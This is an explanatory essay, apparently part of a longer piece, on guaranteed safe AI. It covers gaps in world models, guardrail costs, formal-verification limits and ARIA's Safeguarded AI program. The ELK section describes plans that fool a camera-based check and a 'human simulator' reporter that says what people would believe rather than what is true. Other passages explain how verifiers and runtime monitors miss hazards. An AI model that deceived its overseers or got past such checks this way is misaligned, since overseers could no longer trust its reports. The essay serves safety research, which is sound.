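The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of what can happen. A delivery robot's world model that contains only the robot's position doesn't meet this requirement, because it leaves out whether the floor is wet. But the verifier can't detect the omission, because it checks safety using only the model. Someone has to establish by other means that the model covers the hazard, and most of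 the dispute about these proposals is over whether this can be done.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, that is 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. ε is hard to find because it has to include every error that matters to the specification. An engineer who estimated it from the delivery robot's model error would get zero, even though the robot breaks glasses.

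### Guardrails as costs on predicted latents

Yann LeCun, who also worked on the instability proof with Toso and colleagues, proposed a design without a separate verifier in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The safety rules are part of the cost that the planner minimizes. The world model predicts a series of latents for each sequence of actions, and a cost module scores each predicted latent s:

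C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which engineers fix in advance and training can't change. The TC terms are trained critics that estimate future intrinsic costs, and u and v are weights. In later talks, LeCun called safety terms of this kind *guardrails*. They are appealing because they apply to every plan, including plans for tasks the system was never trained on.

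Suppose a robot has to carry a knife across a kitchen, and its planner chooses the movement with the lowest total penalty. A fast movement has a penalty of 2 and a slow one has a penalty of 4, and a guardrail adds 10 to the fast movement if a person is within reach. With a person nearby, the totals are 12 and 4, so the planner chooses the slow movement. If the encoder has left the person out of the latent state, the totals are 2 and 4, and the planner chooses the fast one. Raising the guardrail's penalty from 10 to 1,000 makes no difference, because the guardrail never activates.

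Fixing the rule in advance is also a problem because the numbers in a learned latent have no fixed meaning, and retraining the encoder can change which of them represent a person's position. A hand-written rule about people therefore needs a trained network to find people in the latent. That network makes mistakes, and a planner that searches through thousands of plans can find them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn more generally that a stand-in for harm can track real harm well in normal situations and stop doing so once a system optimizes against it.

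In LeCun's design, another module adjusts the weights to suit the current task, so engineers would also have to stop it from lowering a guardrail's weight. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued more broadly in a 2023 essay on the paper that nobody yet knows how to write intrinsic costs that would reliably make such a system treat people well.

### The diamond in the vault

A check can also fail when the latent does contain the hazard. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study a system that judges plans by predicted camera images. Their example is a vault with a diamond inside and automated defenses against thieves. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* summarizes the setup:

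1. Engineers train a predictor to forecast the vault's video from the current video and a plan for the defenses.
2. They train a planner to find plans after which the predicted video still shows the diamond.
3. They look for a way to ask what else the predictor expects, such as a screen in front of the camera.

The third step matters because one plan might stop the thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. Both plans produce the same final image, so a check on the image passes both.

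This resembles the wet tile, but the information disappears at a different point:

| | Where the safe and dangerous cases look the same | Do their latents differ? | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the vault | In the predicted image | Yes, if the predictor represents the screen | Reading the latent |
| Wet tile | In the latent itself | No | A different encoder or another sensor |

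Representing the screen helps the predictor because the screen affects what the camera will show. Similarly, a video model may work out the positions and speeds of objects because they help it predict the next frame, according to the abstract of a talk by Christiano that Gerlach posted. But the wetness of the tile doesn't help the delivery robot's model with any prediction it has to make.

Reading the latent is difficult. The obvious method is to train a second network, called a reporter, to answer "Is the diamond still there?", but engineers can train it only on cases where people know the answer. *Core assumptions of ELK* contrasts two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* reports whether the diamond is in the vault, and a *human simulator* reports whether a person would believe that it is. If engineers have 1,000 labeled cases that people judged correctly, both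 reporters get all 1,000 right. They disagree only when the camera image is misleading, and nobody has correct labels for those cases.

*AnySafe* addresses an easier version of this problem, because it could train its projector on correct positions. If the planner is capable enough, correct labels may not exist for the plans that matter most.

The two problems can also occur together. Once a picture covers the camera, the predictor no longer needs to represent what happens to the diamond behind it, and may represent only the picture. A perfect reporter could then report that the camera was covered, but not whether the diamond was still there. That would be enough for the engineers to reject the plan, but only if they had thought to ask about the camera.

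### What a proof about a Mars lander covered

The best-known objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof applies to a model, and the model may not match the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates this with the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used the verification tool PropCheck to prove that flaws in the onboard software's code wouldn't cause it to fail. The proof didn't cover the descent through the atmosphere or the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, eliminating every software fault would reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40.

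Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most are much harder to model than a lander. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was near the limit of the field. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require data on the body's starting condition and a simulation of its roughly 36 trillion cells over years. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals to prove DNA harmless would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

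Dickson also points out that even a correct proof about a DNA synthesizer doesn't show that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes. Small systems have the same problem. A proof about a latent safety filter might not apply to the robot if the robot runs a different version of the encoder or someone has moved the camera.

### How the defenders answer

Nora Ammann, who worked on the 2024 paper and now directs a research program in this area, answered these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model and that no model matches the world perfectly. Martínez Suñé, a verification researcher, adds in a comment on Dickson's essay that the approach requires only a quantifiable limit on the failure rate, not a rate of zero. Both sides accept that any guarantee is conditional, but they disagree about how often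 anyone can meet the conditions and still have a useful guarantee.

Ammann's main answer is that a model can be sound without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people this way, with a set of possible behaviors instead of one prediction. Suppose a robot moves at up to 1 meter per second and a person can run at up to 3. If the person is 6 meters away, the gap will still be at least 2 meters after a second, whatever the person does. If the person is 2 meters away, the model can't rule out a collision and the robot has to stop, so it would never move in a crowded room.

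Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. A check could compare each protein that a virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a body, and reject the virus's DNA if any pair might let the virus into a cell. Ammann acknowledges that this would also reject some useful gene therapies. The critics doubt that such approximations can be both sound and useful. In separate comments on Ammann's reply, they dismiss the idea that anyone could build them for serious problems and ask what a sound approximation of human psychology would look like.

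The cases in earlier sections support the critics for models with learned latent spaces. Reed and colleagues' sound method left about half of a two-dimensional latent space uncertified in their tests with obstacles, and Delgrange and colleagues' error bounds were too large to be informative. The defenders have a better case where people can write the model by hand, as Lutkus and colleagues did for two cars.

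Another answer is to use models that people can read. An expert can notice that floor wetness is missing from a list of named variables, but not from 192 unlabeled numbers. Ammann wants AI to help experts write such models and to suggest counterexamples, while people remain able to audit the result. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes a compromise in which an agent learns a predictive model and builds a symbolic one alongside it. However, an audit finds only the omissions the auditors think of. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that for something as complex as human behavior, a readable model may have to be less accurate.

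The defenders also don't rely on the model alone. Ammann proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup when observations depart from the model's predictions. One version, called the black-box simplex architecture, works like this:

1. An advanced controller, which nobody has verified, proposes an action.
2. The verifier checks whether the backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next two steps.
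3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over.

The verifier only has to check a short way ahead, which makes verification much easier. The design resembles the Skittles filter with its fallback policy, and it has the same weakness if it runs on a latent. The check in step 2 fails when the latent merges a state the backup can recover from with one it can't, and the monitor misses hazards that cause no prediction error, such as the wet tile.

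The last answer is to narrow the goal. Ammann recommends the approach for areas that science understands well and that aren't chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. Steve Omohundro, another author of the 2024 paper, adds in the discussion under Dickson's essay that engineers can design new systems to make proofs about them possible, instead of trying to verify existing ones. A reply in the same discussion points out that proofs have limits even for software. Engineers can prove that a program never overruns its memory, but they can't easily prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests, because the specification would have to describe all the ways the program could affect other systems.

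### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the labor of writing proofs limited all of this. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). AI systems now do much of this work. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. In 2026, a team used AI to translate the widely used compression library zlib into the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

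Computers check such proofs, so the AI that wrote them doesn't have to be trustworthy. But people still have to decide what to prove. An AI could easily prove that the reactor's barrier 1 − z meets its rate condition, and the proof would be correct even if the reactor overheated.

Easily produced proofs help more if engineers state the theorem about the true state instead of the latent. For the reactor, the claim would be that true safety h never becomes negative. The proof checker won't accept that claim without a limit on how much h can vary among states with the same latent. The engineers would have to supply the limit or write it down as an assumption, which makes the gap visible either way. Closing the gap takes knowledge of the reactor, which a proof assistant can use only if someone has modeled the heat. Dickson similarly says that AI has helped much more with proving than with modeling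 and specification. Ammann expects AI to help with those as well, but agrees in the 2026 letter that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system remains hard.

The largest public attempt to build guaranteed safe AI has changed course because of this progress. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million program at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple set it up to develop what ARIA called a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would find and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams across the UK received funding to develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees. Then the program dropped much of its original plan:

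- In November 2025, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why the program had stopped selecting teams to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper. General models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The program moved £18 million from this work to its tools for modeling and proof.
- ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that the program also canceled a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, although the existing projects continue. It now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that use AI to prove software and hardware secure.
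- Ammann's program thesis of May 2026 says that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient instead.

The tools are meant to let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together, while people audit them. Some ARIA-funded projects develop the mathematical languages for this, including ways to over-approximate real systems soundly. One project has produced mathematical models of drug supply chains, after interviews with more than 80 people who work in them.

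ARIA attributes the shift to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to Dickson's objection. But the shift also moves the program toward problems where the objection is weakest. A proof about software can refer to the exact code that will run, whereas a proof about a robot can refer to its surroundings only through the output of its camera and encoder. The 2026 thesis says that as AI writes more of the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to check most carefully.

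### What a guarantee has to state

A high accuracy score can't take the place of those assumptions. Wang and colleagues, whose survey of world-model safety cites 163 works, point out that errors can enter through the observations, the memory, the predictions, the scoring of plans, their execution or later updates. A guarantee made inside a latent world model would have to state at least the following:

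1. **Which hazards it covers.** The guarantee should also say how often each kind of hazard may get through, because an overall limit can hide a high miss rate for one kind, as it did for the block in the maze.
2. **Which sensors it relies on, and in what conditions.** Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers validated in good visibility. The car has to detect when visibility deteriorates and work out what that means for safety.
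3. **Which states share a latent.** Engineers need a limit on how much true safety can vary among them, or evidence that safe and dangerous cases have different latents. Scene pairs like those in the maze can provide that evidence.
4. **Which error bound it uses.** The guarantee should say whether the bound limits the average error or the worst one, how long it holds, and whether it applies to each moment, each run or a long-run average.
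5. **Which actions it covers.** The guarantee should name the planner as well as the range of actions. If the planner, the encoder or the backup controller changes, engineers have to check the bound again.

For the delivery robot, such a guarantee might read: "At speeds up to 1 meter per second, on routes this planner chooses, the robot slips and breaks a glass in at most 1 in 1,000 deliveries, if its floor-moisture sensor works and its encoder gives wet and dry tiles different latents." Engineers could test every part of that guarantee, but it wouldn't cover the danger from the electrical cable that the wheels are wearing through on the long route.
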